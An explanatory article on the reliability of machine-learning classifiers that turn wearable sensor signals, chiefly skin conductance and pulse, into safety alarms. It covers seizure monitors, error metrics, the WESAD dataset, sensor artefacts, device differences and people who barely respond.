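# How reliable are machine-learning classifiers on wearable body signals when safety depends on them?

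## What do wearable sensors measure, and how does a signal become an alarm?

Wearable monitors are wristbands, watches, armbands and chest straps that record signals from the body, such as the pulse, movement and the electrical conductance of the skin. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples how to sort new ones, assigns those signals a label such as "stressed", "fatigued" or "having a seizure". Some devices only display the label, while others raise an alarm that somebody is supposed to act on.

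NightWatch is a sensor that a child with epilepsy can wear on one arm while asleep. It measures movement and heart rate through the night and alerts a carer, such as a parent in the next room, when the readings cross certain thresholds. *Performance of the NightWatch seizure detection device on the leg* examines this device.

An alarm might fail to sound when the child has a tonic–clonic seizure, the convulsive kind in which the body stiffens and then jerks. These seizures carry the highest risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Most of these deaths happen without a witness, and *Dead in the Night* reports that supervision at night is associated with a lower risk. Nobody knows exactly how a second person helps, but repositioning the patient and giving oxygen are both associated with shorter seizures and better breathing. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure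 Detection Wearable System* cites a comparison of 255 SUDEP cases with 1,148 controls, which suggests that attendance or seizure control might prevent 69% of SUDEP deaths among people who have tonic–clonic seizures and live alone. These findings support having someone present, but *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management* reports no evidence that wearables lower the risk of SUDEP.

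False alarms are common when children are waking up. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* analysed 2,876 NightWatch alarms from 65 children, and 30% of the false ones fell between six and nine in the morning. An occasional false alarm does little more than disturb a parent's sleep, but carers who get many can stop using the device, or become desensitised and start to ignore the alarms, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. They can then miss a seizure even if the sensor detected it.

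A monitoring use is safety-critical when someone can come to harm because a person relied on the system and it gave a wrong answer or no answer. The term describes the use, so the same wristband can be safety-critical in one setting and not in another. An error in a chart of last week's stress leaves an odd bump, but if a parent stops checking on a child because of the wristband, an error can leave a convulsion unattended. Being roughly right over a month can be enough for a wellness tracker, whereas an alarm has to be right about a particular person at a particular minute. The evidence behind a wellness score is also often unavailable. Vos, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices*, point out that consumer devices generally show stress levels in an app without letting researchers extract the raw recordings.

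The other main group of safety-critical uses is in workplaces. *Electrodermal Activity and Sweat Rate Sensing Technologies for Occupational Health Monitoring* (Tonello, Berti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of workers. Fourteen of them dealt with physical condition, twelve of those in settings such as building sites and farms. The usual aim was to detect fatigue or heat stress early enough to intervene. If the system fails to give a warning, the worker carries on and gets closer to collapse. For a pilot or a train driver, a false alarm may itself be dangerous, because it draws attention away from the controls.

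### Sweat, nerves and conductance

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the changing electrical conductance of the skin. The sweat glands are controlled by the sympathetic nervous system, the branch of the involuntary nervous system that readies the body for effort or threat. When sympathetic nerve fibres fire, sweat rises through narrow ducts into the outermost layer of skin, which is dead, dry and a poor conductor. Dawson, Schell and Filion, in *The Electrodermal System*, compare the ducts to a set of variable resistors wired in parallel. The more ducts fill, and the higher the sweat stands in them, the more easily current passes. Conductance begins to rise about a second before any moisture appears on the surface.

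A device typically measures skin conductance by holding a small constant voltage V across two electrodes and reading the current I. Conductance is I/V, expressed in microsiemens (µS), and 5 µS corresponds to a resistance of 200,000 ohms. There is good evidence linking skin conductance to sympathetic nerve activity. When researchers recorded from the nerves and the skin at the same time, bursts of nerve activity and rises in conductance were closely correlated, at least at ordinary room temperatures.

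The signal consists of a slowly drifting level, called the tonic component, and brief rises above it, called the phasic component. The tonic level is typically between 2 and 20 µS. According to Dawson and colleagues, a rise usually begins 1 to 3 seconds after the stimulus, takes another 1 to 3 seconds to peak, adds 0.1 to 1.0 µS, and loses half its height in the next 2 to 10 seconds. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (Posada-Quintero and Chon, 2020) gives a wider range for the time to peak, 0.5 to 5 seconds. A person sitting quietly produces one to three such rises a minute for no identifiable reason.

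These figures describe healthy young adults with gelled electrodes on the palm or fingers, where sweat glands are dense. A wristband usually has dry electrodes at a less favourable site, and poor contact there causes additional faults. Levels also vary widely between people. A reading of 8 µS may be low for one wearer and high for another, so it is hard to interpret without some information about the wearer.

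EDA shows arousal but not its cause. Fear raises it, and so do a deep breath, a change of posture, or a warm room. *Time-varying analysis of electrodermal activity during exercise* describes how the level rises during exercise because the body recruits more sweat glands and each gland secretes more. Any of the senses can also set off a response, going by the finding in the title of *The Five Basic Human Senses Evoke Electrodermal Activity*. Posada-Quintero and Chon trace separate routes in the brain for heat control, gross movement, fine motor control, emotion and attention, all of which end at the same glands. A firefighter on a staircase is hot, moving, attentive and possibly frightened, and all of these can affect the same conductance trace. Even careful measurement can't separate their effects unless other information in the data distinguishes them.

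That is one reason most devices carry other sensors. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light into the skin and measures how much the tissue absorbs or reflects. Each heartbeat changes the volume of blood under the sensor, so the light varies with the pulse, and software uses the peaks to calculate heart rate and the variation in the time between beats. A small thermometer against the skin measures skin temperature, which depends on the surroundings as well as on blood flow.

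An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. It directly registers the jerking of a convulsion, which EDA cannot, and it can show when movement may have disturbed the other sensors. The best-tested seizure wristband combines it with EDA, which helps rule out vigorous movements that aren't seizures.

### Thirty seconds through the pipeline

Most systems process the signal in roughly the same order. The example below follows an imaginary train driver at 2:05 p.m., with invented readings. Most of the settings come from *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026), which surveyed the field and compared its methods on five datasets.

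The wristband measures skin conductance four times a second. The software divides the signal into short stretches called windows and gives each one a single classification. A 30-second window holds 120 readings. The driver's readings stay near 6.0 µS for twelve seconds, rise to 6.4 µS over the next two, and fall back to 6.2 µS by about the nineteenth second.

Before any analysis, software repairs or discards readings that skin is unlikely to produce, such as a sudden drop to zero when the strap lifts. Many teams also apply a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid jitter. Filtering may matter less than its popularity suggests, since a 1 Hz filter barely changed Liu and Ning's scores once they had chosen a good method for the next step. They also rescaled each recording to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that people with resting levels of 6 µS and 12 µS would give the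 classifier similar inputs. This is reasonable in a study, but it uses the entire recording, including readings taken after the window being classified. A live alarm doesn't have those later readings, so it would have to estimate the driver's normal range from earlier wear.

Decomposition then separates the slow (tonic) part of the signal from the fast (phasic) part. The most common method, cvxEDA, models the signal as y = t + p + ε, where t is the tonic part, p is the phasic part and ε is noise. In the original units, the driver's t rises from 6.00 to 6.05 µS, while p contains a single bump of just under 0.4 µS.

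Next, the software condenses the window into features, a fixed list of summary numbers including the number of responses, their height and rise time, the average tonic level, and measures of irregularity. Liu and Ning compute 116 features and keep 84 after dropping near-duplicates. For the driver's window, these features include a count of one response and a rise time of two seconds.

The list of features goes to the classifier. A random forest, among the best performers in the benchmark, is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on the features and then votes. If 71 out of 100 trees vote for stress, the window scores 0.71. Neural networks can work directly on the signal instead, but they performed slightly worse in this comparison.

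To turn a score such as 0.71 into an alarm, someone has to choose the threshold that counts as "stress" and how many windows must pass it. Waiting for several windows filters out isolated errors but delays the alarm. If the rule needs w windows of length L, each starting s seconds after the last, the earliest possible alarm comes after L + (w − 1)s. Three 30-second windows laid end to end take 90 seconds, which is fine for a stress diary but rather long for a convulsion. Real events also begin in the middle of windows. Liu and Ning cut their windows within labelled stretches, so none of them straddles the change from calm to stress, but a device in use has to classify windows that do.

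The wristband then has to send the alert to a phone or a control room, where someone has to notice it and decide whether to believe it. The accuracy figures in the stress literature measure how well the classifier labels each window of sensor data, so they don't account for alerts missed because a phone battery is dead or dismissed by a sceptical supervisor.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical night of eight hours and twenty minutes, a monitor classifies 1,000 windows of 30 seconds each, and 20 of them contain a real event.

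| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of uneventful windows in which it raises no alarm, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four alarms are therefore false, despite the high specificity.

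The false alarm rate is the number of alarms without a real event per 24 hours of wear. If every positive window sounded its own alarm, this monitor would produce 141. Requiring three positive windows in a row would reduce that to about one false alarm in eight nights if errors were independent. The real improvement is smaller because a loose strap or an overheated bedroom can spoil twenty windows in a row. The rule also makes the monitor miss more real events. If errors were independent, an event lasting exactly three windows would trigger an alarm about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Scores per window can therefore differ a lot from scores per event, and it matters which a study reports.

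The monitor's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct, is 94.7%. A device that never raises an alarm would miss every event but have a higher accuracy, 98%, because 980 of the 1,000 windows are uneventful.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) guards against this. Write TP for true alarms, TN for correct silences, FP for false alarms and FN for missed events. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

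MCC runs from −1 to 1 and is high only when the system does well on both classes. The monitor in the table scores 0.43. For the silent device, the formula divides by zero, so the score is set to 0 by convention. The opposite failure occurred when Liu and Ning trained one type of neural network on five datasets together, and the network labelled almost every window as stress. On average, its sensitivity was 0.949, which looks excellent on its own, but its specificity was 0.109 and its MCC only 0.083.

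MCC doesn't account for how harmful each type of error is, and a missed convulsion can do far more harm than a false alarm that wakes someone. Evaluations of safety-critical classifiers therefore still have to report sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately.

### The WESAD dataset

Much of what researchers believe about detecting stress from the wrist comes from a dataset called WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection). At least eleven of the 22 EDA-only studies that Liu and Ning list use it. In *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) recruited 17 graduate students at a Bosch research facility in Germany and excluded two because of sensor malfunction, leaving twelve men and three women with a mean age of 27.5. The study did not admit heavy smokers, pregnant women or people with mental disorders or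 chronic or cardiovascular disease.

Each person attended one session of about two hours. A chest strap recorded heart activity, breathing, muscle activity, temperature and movement at 700 Hz, along with EDA from electrodes on the abdomen. An Empatica E4, a research wristband worn on the non-dominant wrist, recorded EDA and skin temperature at 4 Hz, pulse by PPG at 64 Hz and movement at 32 Hz. The same wristband appears in 18 of the 23 public datasets that Liu and Ning count from 2018 onwards.

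The session began with a 20-minute baseline, in which participants sat or stood at a table with magazines. In the amusement phase, they watched eleven funny clips totaling just over six minutes. The stress phase was the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure. Participants had three minutes to prepare a speech on their strengths and weaknesses, then spoke for five minutes, without notes, to three people they believed were human resources specialists. They then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. A seven-minute guided meditation followed each of these two phases, and about half the participants did the phases in reverse order. Each window of data was labeled by the phase it came from, so every window from the speech and the arithmetic counts as "stress".

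Schmidt and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to distinguish stress from baseline and amusement combined, testing each person with a classifier trained on the other fourteen. The best result, from all the chest signals except movement, was 93% accuracy. Always answering "not stressed" would have scored 69.94%. Among the single wrist signals, the pulse scored 85.8% with its best algorithm, EDA 79.7%, movement 71.7%, and skin temperature 69.2%, slightly worse than the constant answer. Breathing was the strongest single signal, at 88.1%, but participants talked during the stress phase and were mostly silent otherwise, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may partly have learned to detect speech.

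The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection)* (2018) lists 63 million instances in the dataset. Schmidt and colleagues extracted about 133,000 windows from it, each 60 seconds long and starting a quarter of a second after the previous one, so neighbouring windows are nearly identical. All the windows come from fifteen people.

It also has an unusually high share of stress, at 30% of those windows. At that share, 87% of alarms would be correct for a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity as the night monitor in the table. Only 25% of the night monitor's own alarms were correct, with events in 2% of its windows.

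## What goes wrong where the sensor meets the skin?

A slipping strap changes a classifier's input as easily as fear does. For safety, the direction of the change matters most. A fault can cause a missed alarm if it makes the trace resemble a calm person's, or a false alarm if it makes the trace resemble arousal. Unless software treats a flat zero as missing data, the classifier receives it as an extremely low conductance and will probably output "calm".

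| Fault | Change in the EDA trace | What it resembles | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry electrodes, newly put on | Low level and small responses, then a slow climb | Calm, then mild arousal | Missed alarm, later perhaps a false one |
| Loose strap, partial contact | Lower level, smaller responses | Calm | Missed alarm |
| Strap lifted off | Sudden fall to zero | Missing data, or calm if nothing checks | Missed alarm |
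| Pressure or a shifting electrode | Abrupt step or spike | Arousal | False alarm |
| Heat or exercise | Rising level, well-formed responses | Arousal | False alarm |
| Cold, dry skin | Low level, few responses | Calm | Missed alarm |
| Saturation | Flat line at the top of the range | Arousal by level, calm by responses | Either |
| Coarse quantisation | Staircase instead of a curve | Many tiny responses, or none | Either |

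### Too little moisture, too little contact

Gelled electrodes supply their own conductive moisture, but the dry metal contacts on most wristbands depend on sweat collecting underneath them, so the signal starts low and rises gradually after someone puts the band on. Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, had volunteers sit still for 15 minutes before any task, partly to let the contact settle, but were unsure whether that was long enough. *Seizure-related differences in biosignal 24-h modulation patterns* dropped the first 20 minutes of every wristband recording. Researchers can discard those minutes, but a driver who puts on the band at the start of a shift gets 20 minutes of doubtful monitoring. If the software learns the wearer's normal range during that time, it will set the range too low, and ordinary readings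 later in the day may look like arousal.

Contact can also fail later. Thammasan, Stuldreher and colleagues (2020), in *A Usability Study of Physiological Measurement in School Using Wearable Sensors*, recorded 86 Dutch teenagers through a school day, with gelled electrodes on the palm. Most losses of contact were brief, typically about 0.4 seconds. Many teams apply a smoothing filter first, which can hide losses this short. The filter spreads a sharp drop over neighbouring readings, so the bottom of the dip may rise above the cut-off for impossible values, and the software then keeps it. Thammasan and colleagues therefore recommend removing very low readings before any filtering, along with two seconds on either side and any remaining segment shorter than six seconds.

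The effect of cold is harder to detect because the sensor is working properly. Sweat glands secrete less and their ducts hold less sweat, so a frightened person in a cold store may produce a trace like that of a calm person in an office. The evidence for this is indirect. Cosoli, Mansi and colleagues (2023), in *Wearable devices and Machine Learning algorithms to assess indoor thermal sensation*, put 76 people in rooms at about 16, 24 and 31 °C and trained classifiers to tell who felt cold and who felt hot. The best classifier reached 86% accuracy, which shows that room temperature alone can change a set of body signals enough for a classifier to detect. The result doesn't isolate the effect on sweat, because the classifier's inputs could include skin temperature and brain waves as well as EDA.

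At the other extreme, the signal exceeds the range the circuit can measure. Kleckner, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Simple, Transparent, and Flexible Automated Quality Assessment Procedures*, studied 20 children with autism who wore a sensor at home. The sensor's upper limit was a little over 60 µS, and the middle 95% of readings ran from 0 to 65 µS, so the readings reached both ends of its range. At the upper limit, the sensor records the highest possible average level and no responses. Whether the classifier labels that as arousal or calm depends on which of these two features it weighs more heavily.

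Quantisation is the rounding that happens when a device stores a smooth signal as a limited set of values. The sensor in the school study divides the range from 2 to 100 µS into 16,384 steps, so neighbouring values are about 0.006 µS apart. Noise can make the recorded signal flicker between steps, and software may count the flickers as responses. Thammasan and colleagues compared recordings from people who wore the same device and a laboratory system while sitting still, and found many small peaks in the wearable trace where the laboratory trace had none. Ignoring peaks under 0.05 µS removed too many, leaving one response in their example, compared with 16 in the laboratory trace. Savitzky–Golay filtering, which fits a short curve through each stretch of about three seconds, removed most of the flicker and kept the height of the real peaks.

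### Movement, pressure and heat

Pressing on an electrode, or sliding it across the skin, changes the contact almost instantly, whereas a genuine skin-conductance response takes a second or more to rise. Most rules for spotting artefacts, the parts of a signal not produced by the process being measured, rely on this difference. Gashi, Di Lascio and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Artifacts in Ambulatory Electrodermal Activity Data*, compiled such rules for human annotators. For instance, a five-second segment counts as an artefact if conductance jumps by more than 0.1 µS in under a second without forming a peak, or if the segment contains three or more separate peaks.

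Large movements leave artefacts that are easy to see in the signal. In *Examining the Association Between Electrodermal Activity and Problem Behavior*, a study of students with severe autism, they appeared as spikes followed by a drop to zero as the sensor lost contact with the skin. The researchers threw out 22 records. The artefacts tended to occur when students moved their arms or legs during the behaviour being studied, so data were lost when they were most needed. A convulsion is likely to cause the same problem.

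Small movements are more troublesome. In the school data, the number of peaks above 1 µS was only weakly related to movement (a rank correlation of 0.26). When Thammasan and colleagues counted peaks down to 0.05 µS, the correlation rose to 0.40. They concluded that movement mainly produces small and medium peaks, which are the same size as many genuine responses.

Heat and exercise produce real sweat, so the responses they cause pass every test of shape. Gashi and colleagues call these thermoregulation responses and propose using the accelerometer and the skin thermometer to mark when they are likely. That makes sense for a stress diary, which can lose an hour of gym data. But hot and strenuous stretches make up most of a firefighter's job, and a system that treats them all as unreliable has little data left to use.

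### Wrist, fingers and palm

Skin conductance readings are much lower at the wrist than at the palm or fingers, the traditional sites. The teenagers' palms averaged 16 µS, while Peeters and colleagues cite averages of 1.4 to 2.2 µS for the Empatica E4, the research wristband used to record WESAD. Responses at the wrist are also smaller, so the same amount of noise obscures more of them, and the wrist may sweat more for temperature control. But few people could climb a ladder or work controls all day with electrodes stuck to their palms, so most products measure at the wrist.

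*Wearable Technologies for Electrodermal and Cardiac Activity Measurements* (Ronca, Martinez-Levy and colleagues, 2023) compared an E4 on the wrist with a Shimmer, a research sensor with separate electrodes, on the fingers of 12 resting students. The tonic electrodermal level from the two devices correlated significantly in 10 of the 12. For the Fitbit Sense, a consumer watch, the correlation was significant in two, although the watch reports its own summary of responses instead of the raw signal. Each student contributed nine data points and none was moving, so the E4 result is encouraging only for easy conditions.

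Results are less favourable under stress. *An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses* came from a team that had earlier compared the E4 with a finger sensor. They found its EDA valid only for the total amplitude of responses, and only during strong, sustained stress. Agreement was even poorer in *Selecting optimal wearables for measuring physiological arousal in robot-delivered mindfulness-based exercises*, which compared a Shimmer built into a sock with an E4 on the wrist. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.027.

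These comparisons change both the device and the body site. Peeters and colleagues separated the two by putting an EmbracePlus and a Shimmer3 GSR+ on the same wrist, with their electrodes about a centimetre apart. The EmbracePlus, the E4's successor, has dry electrodes, while the Shimmer3 used gelled ones. Fifty-three healthy volunteers sat quietly, did a slow breathing exercise and then took a Stroop test, which meant naming the ink colour of words such as "yellow" printed in blue. After more breathing, they walked a virtual plank 80 storeys above a city. The researchers inspected every recording and kept those from 41 people.

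| Median reading | EmbracePlus level (µS) | Shimmer3 level (µS) | EmbracePlus responses per minute | Shimmer3 responses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breathing exercise | 0.11 | 1.99 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| First Stroop test | 0.14 | 2.54 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Second breathing exercise | 0.21 | 2.36 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Virtual plank | 0.31 | 3.22 | 1.9 | 12.1 |

The two traces had an average correlation of 0.30. It was above 0.60 in 12 people and negative in seven. Movement explains little of the low correlation, since the average rose only to 0.35 during the seated part of the session. Peeters and colleagues also set limits in advance for how far the devices could differ. Tonic level differed by no more than 1.6 µS for 44% of participants, the summed height of responses was within its limit for 24%, and the number of responses per minute differed by no more than 2.5 for just 5%.

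Both devices registered the plank on all four measures. The Stroop test raised all four on the Shimmer3, but only the tonic level and the average phasic signal on the EmbracePlus. The other two measures count only responses of at least 0.01 µS, and most of the wristband's responses seem to have been smaller than that. Peeters and colleagues conclude that the devices are not interchangeable, and that the EmbracePlus is better suited to detecting large changes within one person than to measuring exact values.

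Neither device provides a ground truth, though. Faults in the Shimmer3 recording caused seven of the twelve exclusions and faults in the EmbracePlus recording caused five, so the gelled reference failed slightly more often. The team also cleaned the skin with alcohol, which guidelines generally discourage and which may have affected the two kinds of electrode differently. Losing data from 12 of 53 people in a quiet, temperature-controlled room suggests that the devices would do poorly on a building site. The errors also tend to be of the more dangerous kind, because a wristband that records no responses during mild stress makes the wearer look calm.

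### How much everyday EDA is usable?

The largest set of recordings comes from epilepsy care. Böttcher, Vieluf and colleagues (*Data quality evaluation in wearable monitoring*, 2022) scored the quality of nearly 128,000 hours of recordings from 632 hospital inpatients and 39 outpatients, all wearing the E4. They classed EDA data as poor quality wherever conductance was below 0.05 µS or changed by more than 20% within two seconds.

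| Study | Wearers and site | What counted as unusable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thammasan and colleagues | Teenagers at school, gelled electrodes on the palm | Readings below 1 µS and their surroundings | 6% |
| Gashi and colleagues | Students and staff in daily life, dry electrodes on the wrist | Segments that both annotators marked as artefacts | 11% |
| Kleckner and colleagues | Children with autism at home, gelled electrodes on the wrist | Out of range, changing too fast, or sensor too cold or too hot | 21% |
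| Böttcher and colleagues | Epilepsy patients, dry electrodes on the wrist or ankle | Below 0.05 µS or changing too fast | 30% |

The definitions differ too much to rank devices or wearers from the table, but it suggests that designers should expect to lose between about 5% and 33% of the signal. Averages also hide differences between wearers and times of day. In the school study, 11 students lost 29% of their data on average and the other 74 lost under 2%. In the epilepsy recordings, 75% of EDA passed at night and 66% by day, which favours alarms for sleeping patients over alarms for people at work.

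Data can also be lost after the sensor records it. In hospitals, less than 10% of the data went missing when the E4 stored it in its own memory, but about half did when the E4 streamed it to a phone, probably because patients moved out of Bluetooth range. A live alarm has to stream its data unless the classifier runs on the wrist.

Human annotators agree well about which segments are bad. The two who labelled 108 hours for Gashi and colleagues gave the same answer for 96.6% of segments, and five experts in the study by Kleckner and colleagues agreed on 98% of the data. Raw agreement flatters them, because most of the signal is obviously clean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

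κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Gashi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84, which implies that two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 79% of the time. After the team removed flat segments, agreement fell to 90% and kappa to 0.80. Both values are still high, but both groups of annotators worked from written rules, so the figures mainly show that people can apply the same rules consistently.

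In *A Preliminary Study on Automatic Motion Artifact Detection in Electrodermal Activity Data* (2021), Hossain, Posada-Quintero and colleagues labelled artefacts without relying on visual inspection. They recorded the signal from both hands of ten people while only the right hand moved. Arousal should affect both hands alike, so a disturbance in the right-hand trace alone probably comes from the movement.

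Automatic artefact detectors do well on data similar to the data they were developed on. Kleckner and colleagues wrote four rules that matched their experts' consensus on 92% of the data. When Gashi and colleagues adapted these rules to their own recordings, the rules caught 17% of the artefacts. EDA-Explorer, a widely used detector trained on laboratory data, caught 14%. The team's own detector caught 98%, but EDA-Explorer's method caught 90% after retraining on the new recordings, so its weakness lay mostly in the training data.

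EDA-Explorer also tends to wrongly flag high conductance as a fault. Thammasan and colleagues cite an experiment in which it flagged 3–17% of the data in an air-conditioned room and 42–72% outdoors in hot, humid weather. When they divided their own signals by eight, which leaves the shape unchanged, the tool accepted nearly all the data. A monitor that used such a detector to reject poor signals could discard the signal as a worker overheats. Valid data can also be rejected when conductance is low. The EmbracePlus median over the whole session was 0.21 µS. At that level, a genuine response of 0.05 µS is a 24% rise, which would fail the 20% rule from the epilepsy study if it came within two seconds.

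Many teams try to repair damaged parts of the signal as well as detect them. In *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether repair improves the final classification. They trained a neural network on 33 of 43 recordings that experts had corrected by hand. Across all 43, it reduced the error inside damaged stretches by 17.8%. They then applied it to recordings from 11 people doing a virtual-reality balance task, where five kinds of classifier had to distinguish windows before a disturbance from windows after it. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) changed by between −1.35 and +0.93 percentage points, and none of the classifiers clearly improved.

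One reason is that the repair added small bumps of its own. Detection of genuine responses got worse in all 43 corrected recordings, even though the average error fell. Another reason is that only about 4.6% of the balance-task signal was contaminated, so the result may not hold for recordings with five times as much damage. Chai and colleagues also found that classifiers were 11.3 points less accurate on the noisier half of the windows, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points when noisy and clean windows from the same person were compared. People with noisy recordings were evidently harder to classify for other reasons, so the larger gap is weak evidence for cleaning the signal. Of 13 earlier studies that removed artefacts before a task like this, only two had tested the same model with and without the removal.

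### Pulse sensors and skin colour

Contact problems affected PPG more than EDA in the epilepsy recordings, where 60% of the pulse signal passed, compared with 70% of the EDA signal. The pulse signal also had a wider gap between day, when 50% passed, and night, when 71% did. The part of the returning light that varies with the heartbeat is small, and the sensor loses it easily when the band shifts or sunlight leaks in underneath. Rhythmic movement is especially troublesome because a swinging arm can produce regular peaks that software counts as a pulse.

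The readings from a failed pulse sensor may still look normal. *Collecting Real-Life Psychophysiological Data via Wearables to Better Understand Child Behavior* shows a recording in which the wristband kept reporting a heart rate after it had come off the wrist. The EDA and temperature readings fell at the same moment, which is a good reason to check one sensor against another. A monitor that relied on pulse alone could fail to detect that the wristband was off.

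The signal also depends on perfusion, the flow of blood through the skin. Cold narrows the vessels near the surface, so each heartbeat changes the detected light less. The software may then underestimate heart rate by missing beats or overestimate it by counting noise as beats.

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs the sensor's light as it enters and leaves the skin. It absorbs the green light commonly used in watches more strongly than infrared. Darker skin can therefore return a weaker signal, which the same movement distorts more. Böttcher and colleagues mention skin colour as a possible influence but did not analyse it, so there could be a difference between patients that their averages don't show.

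The best-known evidence concerns pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in the blood by comparing how it absorbs red and infrared light. In comparisons with blood samples, they have read too high more often in patients with darker skin. These errors can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen, and they have prompted regulators to reconsider how manufacturers test the devices. The findings don't apply directly to heart rate, because pigment can bias the comparison of red and infrared light, but measuring heart rate requires only the timing of the pulse's peaks, which pigment mainly makes harder to find.

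### When the device changes

The plank walk shows how new hardware can break a model. Suppose a classifier has learned from Shimmer3 data that about seven responses a minute means rest and twelve means stress. An EmbracePlus on the same wrist would typically record about two a minute during the most frightening part of the session, so the classifier would probably label the wearer calm.

Differences between devices are a practical problem because most public datasets come from the E4, which Empatica discontinued in 2025. Peeters and colleagues cite a comparison of simultaneous recordings in which the EmbracePlus gave systematically lower skin conductance values than the E4. The EmbracePlus's smaller electrodes (6 mm instead of 8 mm) may be part of the cause. If those are diameters, the contact area is 44% smaller and covers fewer sweat ducts. That alone wouldn't explain an average of 0.61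 µS on the EmbracePlus against 1.4 to 2.2 µS on the E4. Rescaling each wearer's signal can correct a uniform difference, but it can't restore responses too small for the device to record. A seizure alarm moved to new hardware may have the same problem.

Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, tested how well a finished model transfers to other devices. They recorded 35 students at rest and during mental arithmetic, among other tasks, with several devices at once. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stress window a higher score than a randomly chosen rest window, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on any alarm threshold,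 so a high value doesn't show whether a particular threshold will work on a new device.

Amin and colleagues trained models on heart and EDA data from the other students' E4 wristbands, and these models told arithmetic from rest with a median AUROC of 0.953. A tool they had trained earlier, on other studies, reached only 0.723 with E4 data. They attribute the fall to limitations of the device and its compatibility with the model. But the earlier tool's EDA training data also came from E4s, so the wristband had not changed. When the device did change, to a laboratory system with attached electrodes called a Biopac, the same tool scored 0.999.

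The earlier tool seems to have transferred well on heart data. With heart signals alone, it scored 0.913 on the E4, about the same as the 0.905 from models trained within the study. Adding EDA raised the new models' scores and lowered the earlier tool's, although the versions with and without EDA also used different algorithms. This may be because wrist contact varies so much between studies and wearers that two sets of recordings from the same product can differ as much as recordings from two products. The variation between students fits this explanation. For a quarter of them, the earlier tool had an AUROC of about 0.40 or lower, so it tended to rate them as more stressed at rest than during arithmetic.

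## Why does a classifier that works for most people fail for some?

A classifier can perform well on average and still be useless for some wearers. The tool that misread a quarter of the students wearing the E4 still did fairly well on the group overall, and an otherwise accurate model can fail completely on one WESAD participant, Subject 14. A parent buying an alarm for one child can't tell from the average whether it will work for that child.

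### Strong and weak responders

People differ in their resting conductance, in how much each response adds to it, and in how often responses occur. Psychologists call people with many spontaneous responses electrodermally "labile" and those with few "stable", though the line between them is arbitrary. *Electrodermal Activity Is Sensitive to Sleep Deprivation* drew the line at the median of its sample, which made 86 people labile and 85 stable in the morning session. If a classifier has learned that frequent responses mean stress, it will tend to give labile people false alarms and miss real stress in stable people. Measures of the signal's frequency content may work better across people, because Posada-Quintero and Chon cite evidence that they vary less between people than the tonic level or the number of spontaneous responses does.

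Some people show almost no response. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, say that roughly 20% of healthy adults are "nonresponders", people who rarely or never exceed a minimum response size of 0.01 to 0.05 µS. Other counts differ widely. Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues (2019), in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*, surveyed six months of fear-conditioning research, in which participants learn that a neutral cue predicts something unpleasant. The studies that excluded nonresponders removed 0% to 14% of their participants. In *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, where volunteers saw coloured cues and emotional pictures, 31 of 44 healthy people (70%) failed to exceed 0.01 µS in more than half of their trials.

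Much of this spread comes from the stimuli the researchers used. In a dataset of 119 volunteers that Lonsdorf and colleagues reanalysed, the neutral cues produced no response 48% of the time, but the unpleasant stimulus failed only 10% of the time. A person who barely reacts to a picture may therefore react strongly enough to a real emergency, so EDA may detect terror more reliably than mild strain. Three of the 119 failed to respond to more than two-thirds of the unpleasant stimuli and never responded to the cues. EDA could hardly warn of anything in people like them. Such people are probably more common among wristband wearers than these laboratory figures suggest, because responses at the wrist are smaller.

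Researchers often drop non-responders before the analysis. Rocha and colleagues object that the reliability figures then apply only to responders, and recommend either keeping everyone in or analysing the two groups separately. The same objection applies to classifiers. If a manufacturer tests an alarm only on people with a clear signal but sells it to anyone, it overstates the alarm's sensitivity for some customers.

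Lonsdorf and colleagues link the size of responses to age, sex, ethnicity and the use of oral contraceptives, among other factors. Other medicines can also affect it. Nerves trigger the sweat glands with acetylcholine, so drugs that block this chemical, including some older antihistamines and antidepressants, reduce sweating. The epilepsy drugs topiramate and zonisamide can also reduce sweating, which is a problem for a seizure alarm that relies partly on EDA. Thick or calloused skin should also lower the reading, because sweat has to cross a thicker layer that conducts poorly.

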